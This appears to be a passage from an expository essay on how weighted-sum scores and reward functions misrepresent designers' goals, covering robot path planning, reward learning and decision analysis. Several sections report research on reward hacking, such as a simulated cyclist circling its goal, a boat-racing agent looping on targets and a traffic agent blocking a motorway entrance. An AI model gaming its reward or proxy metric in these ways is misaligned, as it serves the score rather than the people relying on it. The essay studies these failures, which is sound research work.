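Economists study a similar problem in employment contracts. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. The contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on test scores, are an example.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. In their model, the quality of a system's work has several dimensions, an evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has a fixed budget of effort. More effort always improves a dimension, but with diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's true goal. The system acts as if each dimension had the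 following weight:

- evaluated: λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)
- not evaluated: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

In one example, two dimensions each have a true weight of 1. The evaluation covers only the first, also with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, so the system behaves as if the weights were 1 and 0.5. If quality on each dimension grows with the square root of effort, a system with 100 units of effort spends 80 on the first and 20 on the second, while the best split is 50 and 50. Total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1, about 5% lower.

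Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designer would want, and that overall quality always suffers. They divide each dimension's effective weight by its true weight to get a *distortion index*, here 1 and 0.5, which designers could estimate before they release a system. Unevaluated dimensions always have the lowest index. An evaluated dimension can get too much effort if its weight in the evaluation is higher than its true weight.

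The neglect in this example is much milder than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because half of the system's behaviour still follows the true goal. A path planner optimises only its score, which corresponds to λ = 1, where the unevaluated dimension gets no effort.

Neglect is also milder when effort on one dimension happens to improve another, as Wang and Huang point out. A planner that removes needless bends to shorten a path may also make the coffee slosh less, even if sloshing is not in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's cost function rules out this benefit, because more of one feature always leaves less for the rest. Designers of geometric scores often rely on the benefit, which lasts only as long as the two features improve together.

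Wang and Huang expect evaluation coverage to get worse as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every tool and every pair adds one dimension, ten tools add 55 dimensions and twenty add 210. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools soon falls behind the number of dimensions.

However, they go too far when they argue that an evaluation with a single overall score covers only one dimension, whatever goes into it. In their own model, the designer's true goal is also a single number, a weighted sum, and a system that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. A system that maximises a weighted sum neglects the features missing from it, but combining the other features into one number does not by itself cause neglect.

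### Counting one thing twice

After a few bad results, designers tend to add features, and some of the new ones may measure what an old one already does. Suppose a robot arm moves at a constant 0.2 metres per second, so each metre of path takes 5 seconds. A designer who wants quick deliveries sets a penalty of 10 points per metre, and later adds a travel-time penalty of 2 points per second, which looks modest. Over 5 seconds, the new penalty adds another 10 points, so the total penalty is now 20 points per metre.

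| Path | Length | Time | Clearance | Score without time | Score with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 m | 4 s | 4 cm | −4 | −12 |
| Wide | 1.2 m | 6 s | 11 cm | −1 | −13 |

With length and clearance alone, the wide path wins by 3 points. Once the designer adds time, the short path wins by 1, although nobody decided that speed should matter twice as much compared with clearance. In general, if one feature is always c times another, then

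w₁f₁ + w₂(c × f₁) = (w₁ + c × w₂) f₁

so the two act as one feature with a larger weight.

Unlike an omission, double counting can be corrected by changing the weights. The designer could penalise the arm 5 points per metre and 1 point per second to restore the original 10 points per metre, but this works only at the original speed. If someone sets the arm to 0.4 metres per second, a metre takes 2.5 seconds and the total penalty drops to 7.5 points.

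Most overlaps are partial and harder to spot. If the arm can vary its speed, travel time also penalises slow movement but length does not, so there may be a good reason to keep both. Compactness scores overlap too. A deep notch in a district usually lengthens its perimeter and always leaves more empty space inside its convex hull, so averaging the Polsby-Popper and convex hull scores can penalise the notch twice. Van Wageningen and Mchedlidze's advice to combine different kinds of metric also helps here, because features that respond to different flaws are less likely to duplicate each other.

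### Treating a means as an end

A designer may also include a feature because it usually leads to what the person wants. Suppose a robot has to hand someone a cup. The designer gives it 20 points for the handover, which ends the task, and 1 point for every second the cup is within 30 centimetres of the person's hand, because the robot has to bring the cup close before handing it over. The robot earns 25 points if it hands the cup over after 5 seconds near the hand, but 60 if it holds the cup there for a minute without handing it over.

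*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this error in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. The *value* of a state is how much reward the system can expect from then on, compared with its average. Holding the cup beside the person's hand has a high value because the handover is close, but the person gets nothing from it yet. A reward function that treats value as reward rewards the robot for being close to the handover.

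*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses chess as an example of a task where it is easy to avoid choosing the wrong features. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. Players protect their queen only because it helps them win, so the queen needs no reward of its own. Most tasks don't have such a clear list of final goals.

Marklund and colleagues show how much damage a small confusion can do in an example with three states.

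- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An attempt to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε.
- The *instrumental goal* is the means. It comes next and has a reward of −1.
- The *terminal goal* is the end. It has a large reward M, after which the system returns to the common state.

At each step the system can try to move on or stay. Say ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A system that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state. By a formula that Marklund and colleagues derive, its average reward per step is

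ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

This is the best possible result. The worst is −1, for a system that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there.

Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal 5 points instead of −1, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. Staying there earns 5 points per step, while moving on earns an average of about 1.03 per step, because the system then has to get out of the common state again. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, that scores highest on the proxy is therefore to stay forever, which is the worst policy for the person. Any reward above 0.99 points would have the same effect, so even 1% of M is too much for the instrumental goal.

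Marklund and colleagues prove this for any proxy that mixes reward and value. Even if value makes up only a small fixed share of the mixture, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst result. The proof covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing to be too narrow for real tasks. They suggest two warning signs that should apply more widely: the system can reach the real goal only rarely, and it can easily stay in, or return to, a promising state that is worth little in itself.

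Several well-known failures fit this pattern. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for getting closer to a destination and learned to ride around it in circles. In a boat race, a system that earned points for hitting targets along the course kept hitting the same ones and never finished a lap. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, a system with a learned reward function reached the top rung and stayed there.

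The cyclist's reward is a geometric feature, and a fairly simple change can repair it. If the cyclist gains a point for every metre towards the destination and loses one for every metre away, riding in a full circle earns nothing. Marklund and colleagues credit a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and others with a general method for adding rewards for progress without changing which policies are best.

Learning the reward from people can still lead to this error. In one common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure. People prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure to one in which it moves away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. The method assumes that people judge only the rewards within a clip, so it assigns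 a reward to the squares near the treasure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by both reward and value, then with enough data this method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

A program that chooses one fixed layout can still optimize a means instead of the end, though it can't get stuck on a ladder because it has no time steps to repeat. Keeping a cup upright matters only because it helps prevent spills, but the tilt penalty in the original coffee example counted against the best path. Similarly, some people value compact districts mainly as protection against gerrymandering, but Alexeev and Mixon's straight-line maps of Wisconsin offer very little protection.

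### Teaching a robot a missing feature

Designers can't list in advance everything that people might care about, but a person who sees a robot arm pass over a laptop can push it away. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) developed a way for a robot to learn a new feature after such a push. If its existing features can't explain the push well, the robot asks the person for *feature traces*. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

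The person doesn't have to give any numbers. The robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker along each trace and that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one, so every pair of positions on a trace provides a comparison. In one experiment, traces averaged 39 positions, enough for 741 comparisons from one arm movement. The robot uses these comparisons to train a small neural network that gives any position a value for the new feature.

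The robot then adds the feature to its weighted sum with a weight of 0 and goes back to the original push. The more the push changed the feature's total along the path, the more the robot changes the weight. The person has taught the robot in two separate steps what the feature is and how much it matters.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with a method that learns the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. In three tasks with one missing feature, their method came closer to the true reward regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people who were new to the method then taught features to a simulated arm. Their features were less accurate than those of experts but far better than random ones. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify which features a robot is missing. An abstract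 feature such as comfort might also be hard to show by moving an arm.

In a longer study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also had people teach a robot every feature from scratch. The method still did better most of the time, but the results were less clear when beginners taught the features.

A more basic problem is that moving the robot's arm changes several things at once. When someone drags it away from a laptop, it may also move away from the edge of the table, take a longer path and change its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion, so only the laptop's new position can explain the correction.

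The researchers tested this with a laptop next to a cup, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When they taught by moving the arm, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. It relied on measurements they had chosen by hand, such as the arm's distance from each object. Two models that learned such relations themselves avoided too wide an area, and Bobu and colleagues' method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

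In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while it carried an open cup. Bobu and colleagues' method has no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The models that had done worse with the laptop and the cup did best on this test. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with other users.

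People can also tell a robot what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to edit the robot's set of features in response to a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can add a feature for the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that has become irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl. On a scale from 0 (the worst behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), a comparison method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

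Being able to replace features also guards against double counting. A robot that learned to avoid laptops after one complaint and electronics after the next would otherwise penalise the same laptop twice. But all of these corrections depend on a person noticing a problem. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot does some of that work by looking for features that its demonstrations have not covered well enough and asking about them.

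## How weights and units set the ranking

A designer who has found the right features still has to choose their weights. In the first coffee example, the weights were −10 per metre of path, 1 per centimetre of clearance and −2 per degree of tilt. Clearance has the smallest weight but the most influence on the ranking, because influence also depends on how much each feature varies. Across the three paths, clearance varies by 11 centimetres, which is worth 11 points, while tilt varies by 3 degrees, worth 6, and length by 0.5 metres, worth 5.

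### A weight is a rate of exchange

A weight is the number of points given for one unit of a feature, so the ratio of two weights is a trade-off rate. The arm will take a path 10 centimetres longer to gain one centimetre of clearance, because both changes are worth one point. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines such a rate as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for doing less well on another, and lists 12 mistakes that people often make in setting one. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* likewise requires weights to be proportional to the value of one unit of change in each feature. If they are not, the ranking will reflect trades that the decision maker would refuse.

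A useful question for setting the weight on clearance is how much further someone would let the arm travel to keep the cup one centimetre further from the laptop. Asking them how important clearance is doesn't produce that number.

A weight applies to one unit of a feature, so the right weight depends on the unit. If a programmer switches the path length from metres to centimetres but leaves the weight at −10, length has 100 times as much influence. The straight line then scores −800, the upright curve −1,189 and the leaning curve −1,298, so the arm switches to the straight line. The programmer has to change the weight to −0.1 per centimetre to restore the old ranking.

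Even with equal weights, units can determine the ranking. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes discusses applicants to graduate school, whose test scores run from about 500 to 800 and whose grade averages run from 3.0 to 4.0. If a committee adds the two numbers, a two-point difference on the test outweighs the entire range of grades. Dawes calls equal weighting without a common scale "nonsensical".

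### Rescaling by the range of the options

A common remedy is to rescale every feature so that the lowest value among the options becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

(value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This removes the effect of units, so metres and centimetres give the same result. But it makes the trade-off rate depend on which options are in the list. For example, suppose the list has three options, P = (8, 2), Q = (4, 8) and R = (0, 0), scored on two features where more is better. Each feature runs from 0 to 8, and the two rescaled features have equal weights. The list then gains a fourth option, S = (0, 20).

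| Option | Features | Score without S | Score with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 2) | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Q | (4, 8) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| S | (0, 20) | – | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Adding S to the list changes the winner from Q to P, although P and Q stay the same and the program doesn't choose S. S widens the range of the second feature from 8 to 20, so one unit of the first feature, which used to be worth one unit of the second, is now worth 2.5. P has four more units of the first feature than Q and six fewer of the second, so it loses to Q at the old rate and wins at the new one. At the old rate, S would have scored 2.5 and won easily.

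The z-scores in Huang's measure of network diagrams have the same weakness. Adding a drawing with 45 crossings to the earlier three, which had 2, 7 and 6, raises the standard deviation from about 2.65 to about 20. One crossing then lowers a drawing's score by only about an eighth as much as before, while a fixed change in any feature whose spread stays the same has the same effect as before.

Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. If every available path is between 1.20 and 1.21 metres long, rescaling stretches that one centimetre across the whole range from 0 to 1. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* warns that scales based on the available options tend to amplify small differences, and describes a rule meant to prevent the resulting errors, which is to change the weights in proportion to the ranges. In the example with P and Q, the second feature's range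 grew by a factor of 2.5, so raising its weight from 1 to 2.5 restores their original scores.

A designer can also fix the ends of each scale before seeing the options. The ranking of P and Q then can't depend on S. The ends still set the trade-off rate, so someone has to check that going from one end to the other is worth the same on both scales.

### The same wrong weights with different options

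The damage from wrong weights depends on the options as well as the weights. Suppose an option has two features, a and b, neither below 0. The intended goal is 0.4a + 0.6b, but the designer mistakenly swaps the weights, so the proxy is 0.6a + 0.4b.

First suppose the options fill the part of a disc where a² + b² is at most 1. The best option lies on the edge, in the direction of the true weights, at about (0.55, 0.83), and is worth 0.72. Maximizing the proxy gives the mirror image, (0.83, 0.55), which is worth 0.67, or about 8% less.

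If the options instead fill the triangle where a + b is at most 1, the best option is the corner (0, 1), worth 0.6. Maximizing the proxy selects the corner (1, 0), worth 0.4, so the same error in the weights now reduces the value by a third.

The reason is visible if the options are drawn as points on a page, with a line through all the points that have the same proxy score. The optimiser slides this line outwards, keeping the slope set by the weights, and picks the last option it touches. On a disc, a small change in slope moves the point of contact a small distance along the edge. The edge near the best option runs almost parallel to the lines of equal true value, so a small step along it from that option loses very little true value. The exact loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, here about 23 degrees. Halving a small angle cuts the loss to about a quarter.

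The triangle has a straight edge and two sharp corners. The point of contact stays at one corner while the slope changes, then jumps to the other when the larger weight switches from b to a.

| Proxy weights | Loss on the disc | Loss on the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 1.6% | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 8% | 33% |
| 1 and 0 | 45% | 33% |

On the triangle, a designer can be badly wrong about the weights and lose nothing, or almost right and lose a third. On the disc the loss grows gradually, and with extreme weights it becomes larger than on the triangle. If the options filled a square, with a and b each free to reach 1, any positive weights would lead to the corner (1, 1) and no error would cost anything. Weights matter only when the features compete. (These percentages treat a score of 0 as worthless. A different zero point would change them, but not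 which option wins.)

### The case for equal weights

In the 1970s, several psychologists argued that the choice of weights hardly matters in many problems. Dawes describes an attempt to predict the psychology faculty's ratings of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon from their entrance test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. An equally weighted sum of the three standardised features correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. Weights fitted to some students and tested on others gave a correlation of 0.38. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19, though these covered only 23 of the students.

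Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tried 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the sign of each weight correct. In the Oregon example, these averaged 0.39, about as good as the fitted weights. For predicting the grades of 90 students at the University of Illinois, random weights averaged 0.51 and equal weights gave 0.60, while people making the same predictions averaged 0.33.

Equal weights can predict new cases as well as fitted weights do, partly because fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample. Dawes estimates that a designer needs 15 or 20 cases for each feature before fitted weights do better. Different weighted sums of the same features are also often very similar. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although their weights are reversed.

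Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose uncorrelated, standardised features predict a standardised outcome. An error of e in one weight then subtracts e² from the share of variation explained, so an error of 0.1 lowers it by one percentage point. If each true weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and the designer sets them all to 0.5, the average loss is 1/48 per feature, or about 4 percentage points for two features. (Wainer gives half this figure because the calculation doesn't divide by the width of the interval.) The loss is smaller still if the features are positively correlated.

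### Why the argument fails for choices

The theorem needs features that don't pull against each other. With a correlation of r between X and Y, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.93 when r is 0.5, but −0.36 when r is −0.9. In the second case, the two sums give largely opposite rankings.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that the second case is the normal one when people have to choose. An admissions committee can easily choose between two applicants if one has both better test scores and better grades. The hard choices are among the Pareto-efficient options, where a gain on one feature means a loss on another. Even if test scores and grades are positively correlated among all applicants, they are negatively correlated among these. Stillwell and Edwards likewise found that removing the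 options that aren't Pareto-efficient undermines the conditions of Wainer's theorem and makes the result sensitive to the weights.

To measure the effect, McClelland used a family of curves in which the efficient options satisfy

x^a + y^a = 1

The triangle has a = 1 and the disc a = 2, and the curve approaches the square as a grows. McClelland simulated 5,000 options along several of these curves. The correlation between the features was −0.93 on the edge of the disc and still −0.73 when a was 8. For someone with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, an equally weighted score would therefore explain only about 12% of the variation in how much they liked the options on the disc's edge.

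That comparison covers the whole list, but a designer needs only the top option, so McClelland also calculated how much value the chosen option loses. On the edge of the disc, the same person loses about 10% with equal weights and 40% with the weights reversed. Equal weights never lose more than about 8% when a is 8. When a is 1.1, which is close to the triangle, they lose 11% even if the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

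Both sides of this debate cite the same decision. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a handgun bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and their opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets on stopping power and injury, and suggested equal weights because the policymakers couldn't agree on any. The city adopted the resulting bullet, which was better than the old one on both counts. Dawes considered this a success for equal weights. McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could have ranked first under any weights. With both features scaled so that 1 is best, their values for stopping power and low injury were (1, 0), (0.28, 0.86) and (0, 1). Equal weights put the second bullet first. Someone whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7 would value that bullet at 0.45 and the first at 0.7, so they would lose about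 35% of the value they could have had.

These two readings are compatible. Equal weights were enough to find an improvement on the old bullet, because that bullet was not Pareto-efficient. But the two sides disagreed about which of the three remaining bullets was best, and equal weights could not determine that.

In McClelland's analysis, imprecise weights usually lose little value if their order is right. On the edge of the disc, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 for a true weight of 0.25 keeps at least 95% of the value. Newman (1976) compared ways of weighting 11 features of 24 cars, using a Californian automobile club's weights as the standard. With equal weights, the top-ranked car was worth 13% less than the club's favourite by that standard. With weights based only on the club's order of importance, the favourite ranked first. This order is meaningful only once the features share a scale,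 so the problem of units remains. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* reports simulations that added random errors to people's judgments. In these, weights based on ratios, which require more detailed judgments, sometimes did better than weights based only on order.

The choice of weights in a geometric score matters more once a designer starts to optimise the score. Huang's equally weighted score only had to predict how well students read existing drawings, which is the kind of task where Dawes and Wainer expect equal weights to do well. A layout program that maximises the same score soon reaches drawings where it can remove a crossing only by, for example, making the edge lengths less even. The weights then determine whether that trade raises the score.

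### Hackable proxies

A designer who doesn't know the exact weights might at least want a proxy that never reverses the true ranking of two options. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible in reinforcement learning. It calls a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if there are two policies such that the first has a higher expected total under the proxy and the second has a higher one under the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. The proxy may still score two policies equally when one is better under the true reward.

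Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy gives 1 point for each room, so it always ranks cleaning more rooms above cleaning fewer. This is safe because even the two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, more than the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, since it gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen. The threshold is a kitchen value of 2.5, and the proxy alone doesn't show which side of it the true value is on.

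The first proxy is safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan rather than acting at random. The proxy gives 1 point a day for cleaning the attic every day and an average of 0.8 for cleaning only the kitchen on a random 80% of days. The true values are 1 and 1.6, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the finite environments they study, a proxy is unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two functions gives every policy the same total.

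A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum. The features are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less, and the weights are the rewards. Because a policy can choose actions at random, these frequencies can change by tiny amounts, so most policies can be adjusted slightly in every direction. If two sums have different trade-off rates, some of these adjustments raise one sum and lower the other. With the weights from the disc, adding 0.01 to a and taking 0.01 from b raises the proxy by 0.002 and lowers the true value by 0.002.

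The result still holds if the designer considers only policies close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, such as a few thousand stored paths. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite list whose policies don't all behave alike, there is a safe proxy that ranks some policies above others and is not equivalent to the true reward.

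The theorem doesn't measure how much harm a hackable proxy does. On the disc, proxy weights of 0.401 and 0.599 are hackable when the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, but the loss is less than a thousandth of one percent. The theorem also doesn't show that an optimiser will ever reach the misranked pair. The cleaning robot with a valuable kitchen does no harm if it has time for all three rooms, because it cleans them all under either score. The definition also treats a low proxy score for an excellent policy the same as a high proxy score for a bad one, although the optimiser would probably never have found the excellent policy if it was complex. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

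### Experiments with misweighted rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often wrong rewards do harm in four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They defined a true reward and at least one flawed proxy for each task, with nine proxies in all. They trained systems on the proxies, increased the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and checked whether the true reward fell.

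Four proxies had the right features with the wrong weights. The true reward fell as the networks grew for only one of these, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. It did not fall when the penalty for acceleration was too small, or when health in the pandemic or smooth flying had too little weight. The other five proxies measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and the true reward fell for four of them. One replaced travel time with average speed, and the larger networks learned to hold a car at the entrance to a motorway so that the traffic already on it could keep moving.

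This suggests that wrong weights are less dangerous than wrong features, but the researchers tested nine proxies, a small and uneven sample that they invented themselves. The result also depends on how far the weights were off and how strongly the features competed. At least one of the three cases classed as harmless did some harm in a separate test of the flying game, where longer training on a proxy with too little weight on smoothness first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

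### Weights chosen by trial and error

Pan and colleagues chose their errors deliberately. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) instead studied the errors that specialists make unintentionally. They surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The experiment used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The system can eat only if it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The intended goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so it is a weighted sum of four features that are each 1 or 0. The goal can also be written this way, with 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

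Booth and colleagues trained systems on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the systems met the true goal. They then changed one setting of the learning method, ranked the functions again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed how strongly the system discounts future rewards, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. A function that ranked near the top with one setting could therefore rank almost anywhere with another. In a comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

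Someone who adjusts weights until the results look good may be fitting them to the learning method more than to the task. This applies less to a planner that reliably finds the highest-scoring path, since its choice depends only on the score, but it does apply to any search that stops early or gets stuck.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people, mostly students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Even so, 53% of them wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of food and water, the best policy for the reward was not the best for the goal. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions encoded the task correctly, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and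 ended with one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm.

Interviews during the task showed a common cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned them numbers in that order. One chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry and −1 for both. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but rewards add up over time. A system that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that leaves for the food risks many steps at −1 on its way back for a drink. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with every algorithm on offer, yet 97% of participants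 added something to it.

The experiment covers one toy problem and gave participants an hour, less time than a professional would spend. The failures are more striking, however, because participants had only four numbers to set and knew the exact goal.

The gap between easy and hard layouts supports designing a separate reward for each environment, instead of one that has to work everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer do this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. A program then infers a common true reward, using each separate reward as evidence. Other methods learn the weights from people's comparisons between options.

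### Weights that a program recalculates

Some recent systems take most of the weighting out of the designer's hands. Lu, Hsiao and colleagues, in *C3PO*, describe a program from the chip company Nvidia that decides where to put the components of a chip. It has to keep wires short, avoid congestion and make sure that signals arrive on time. At each step it calculates how steeply each term in its objective changes as the components move. The starting weight for a secondary goal is

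(chosen emphasis) × (steepness of the main terms) / (steepness of this term)

If a programmer measures delays in picoseconds instead of nanoseconds, the delay term becomes 1,000 times as steep but its starting weight becomes one-thousandth as large, so the change of units cancels out. The program then adjusts the weights according to how much the goals conflict at that moment, and repeats the calculation at every step.

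The wires on eight chip designs were 3.3% to 16.7% shorter than with a leading commercial tool, measured after all later design stages. Lu and colleagues replaced the whole placement method, including the way it estimates delays, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The automatic weights also make trade-offs that a designer might not have chosen. On one design with 136 large blocks, the wires were 8% shorter, but the number of places where signals arrived too late rose from 14 to 38. The total delay beyond the limit was only about a tenth of a nanosecond. Whether the shorter wires were worth it depends on the chip's purpose, which the steepness of the terms doesn't measure.

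## Preferences that no choice of weights can express

Better weights can't correct every error, whether a designer or a program chooses them. When the features are added up, no weights will select certain options, even ones that a person would rank first.

### A path that never wins

Suppose a robot arm can take three paths, and the designer scores each path's shortness and clearance from a laptop from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Path A is the shortest but almost touches the laptop, so it scores (1, 0). Path C stays furthest from the laptop but is the longest, so it scores (0, 1). Path B scores (0.45, 0.45). The person wants at least 0.4 on both, so only B is acceptable.

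Let w be the weight on shortness and 1 − w the weight on clearance.

- A scores w.
- B scores 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45.
- C scores 1 − w.

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or C always beats B. Yet B is Pareto-efficient, because neither A nor C matches or beats it on both features. Balanced weights are the worst for this person, because B comes last when w is between 0.45 and 0.55 and second otherwise.

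As with the disc and the triangle, the optimiser slides a straight line of equal scores outwards until it reaches the last option. (With three features, the line becomes a plane.) B lies just inside the line from A to C, so the sliding line always passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C. Only options on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points, can come first. If B were at (0.55, 0.55), it would lie beyond the line from A to C and win whenever w was between 0.45 and 0.55.

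The limit is a problem for people who don't think a surplus of one feature makes up for a shortage of the other. Someone whose goal really is a weighted sum of shortness and clearance would never rank B first, so the limit doesn't affect them.

Tossing a coin between A and C would give an average of 0.5 on both features, which is better than B. That might be good enough for someone who cares only about averages over thousands of deliveries. But each delivery would still either brush past the laptop or take the longest route, and the person in this example finds both unacceptable.

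### Missing paths and uneven coverage

People often explore the available compromises by running an optimiser many times with different weights. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why this finds points on every part of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-efficient options, only if the front is convex. In the example with three paths, B lies on a non-convex part of the front, so no choice of weights selects it.

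Obstacles often produce such dents. The path halfway between two gentle curves on the same side of an obstacle is also usable, but the path halfway between one that passes to the left and one that passes to the right goes through the obstacle. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, show the effect with two obstacles and two features, length and closeness to an obstacle. They tried 200 random sets of weights and found 9 distinct paths with a weighted sum, compared with 17 when they scored each path by its worst weighted feature. On a map of 1,000 connected points, they found 11 with the weighted sum and 40 with the worst feature.

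*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in a cluttered indoor space, with 2,000 random sets of weights. The weighted sum produced 15 Pareto-efficient paths, none of them the more balanced paths that run between the obstacles. The worst-feature score produced 69 Pareto-efficient paths.

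These counts probably exaggerate the practical loss, because many of the extra paths are similar. Kalavadia and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of all possible combinations of feature values that at least one of the paths improves on. It rose only from 0.68 to 0.77, and from 0.77 to 0.79 when they added risk as a third feature. Neither team asked people whether they would have preferred the missing paths.

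Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced options, even on a convex front. The sliding line leaves the front where their slopes match, so the weight determines the slope at that point rather than how far along the front it lies. On a nearly straight stretch the slope hardly changes, so a tiny range of weights can cover most of the front.

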